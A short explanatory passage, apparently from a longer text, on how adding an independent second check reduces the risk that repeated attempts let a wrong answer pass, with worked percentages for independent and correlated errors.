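A new check can make the number of attempts much less important. Suppose the 100 people in the running example submit their agreed answer to a second check that none of them has used, and give up if the answer fails. If the second check also accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 and its errors are independent of the first check's, the risk falls from 63% to 0.06%. Even with a million unreported attempts, the risk would be at most 0.1%. But if the second check accepts half of the wrong answers that passed the first, the risk falls only to 32%.
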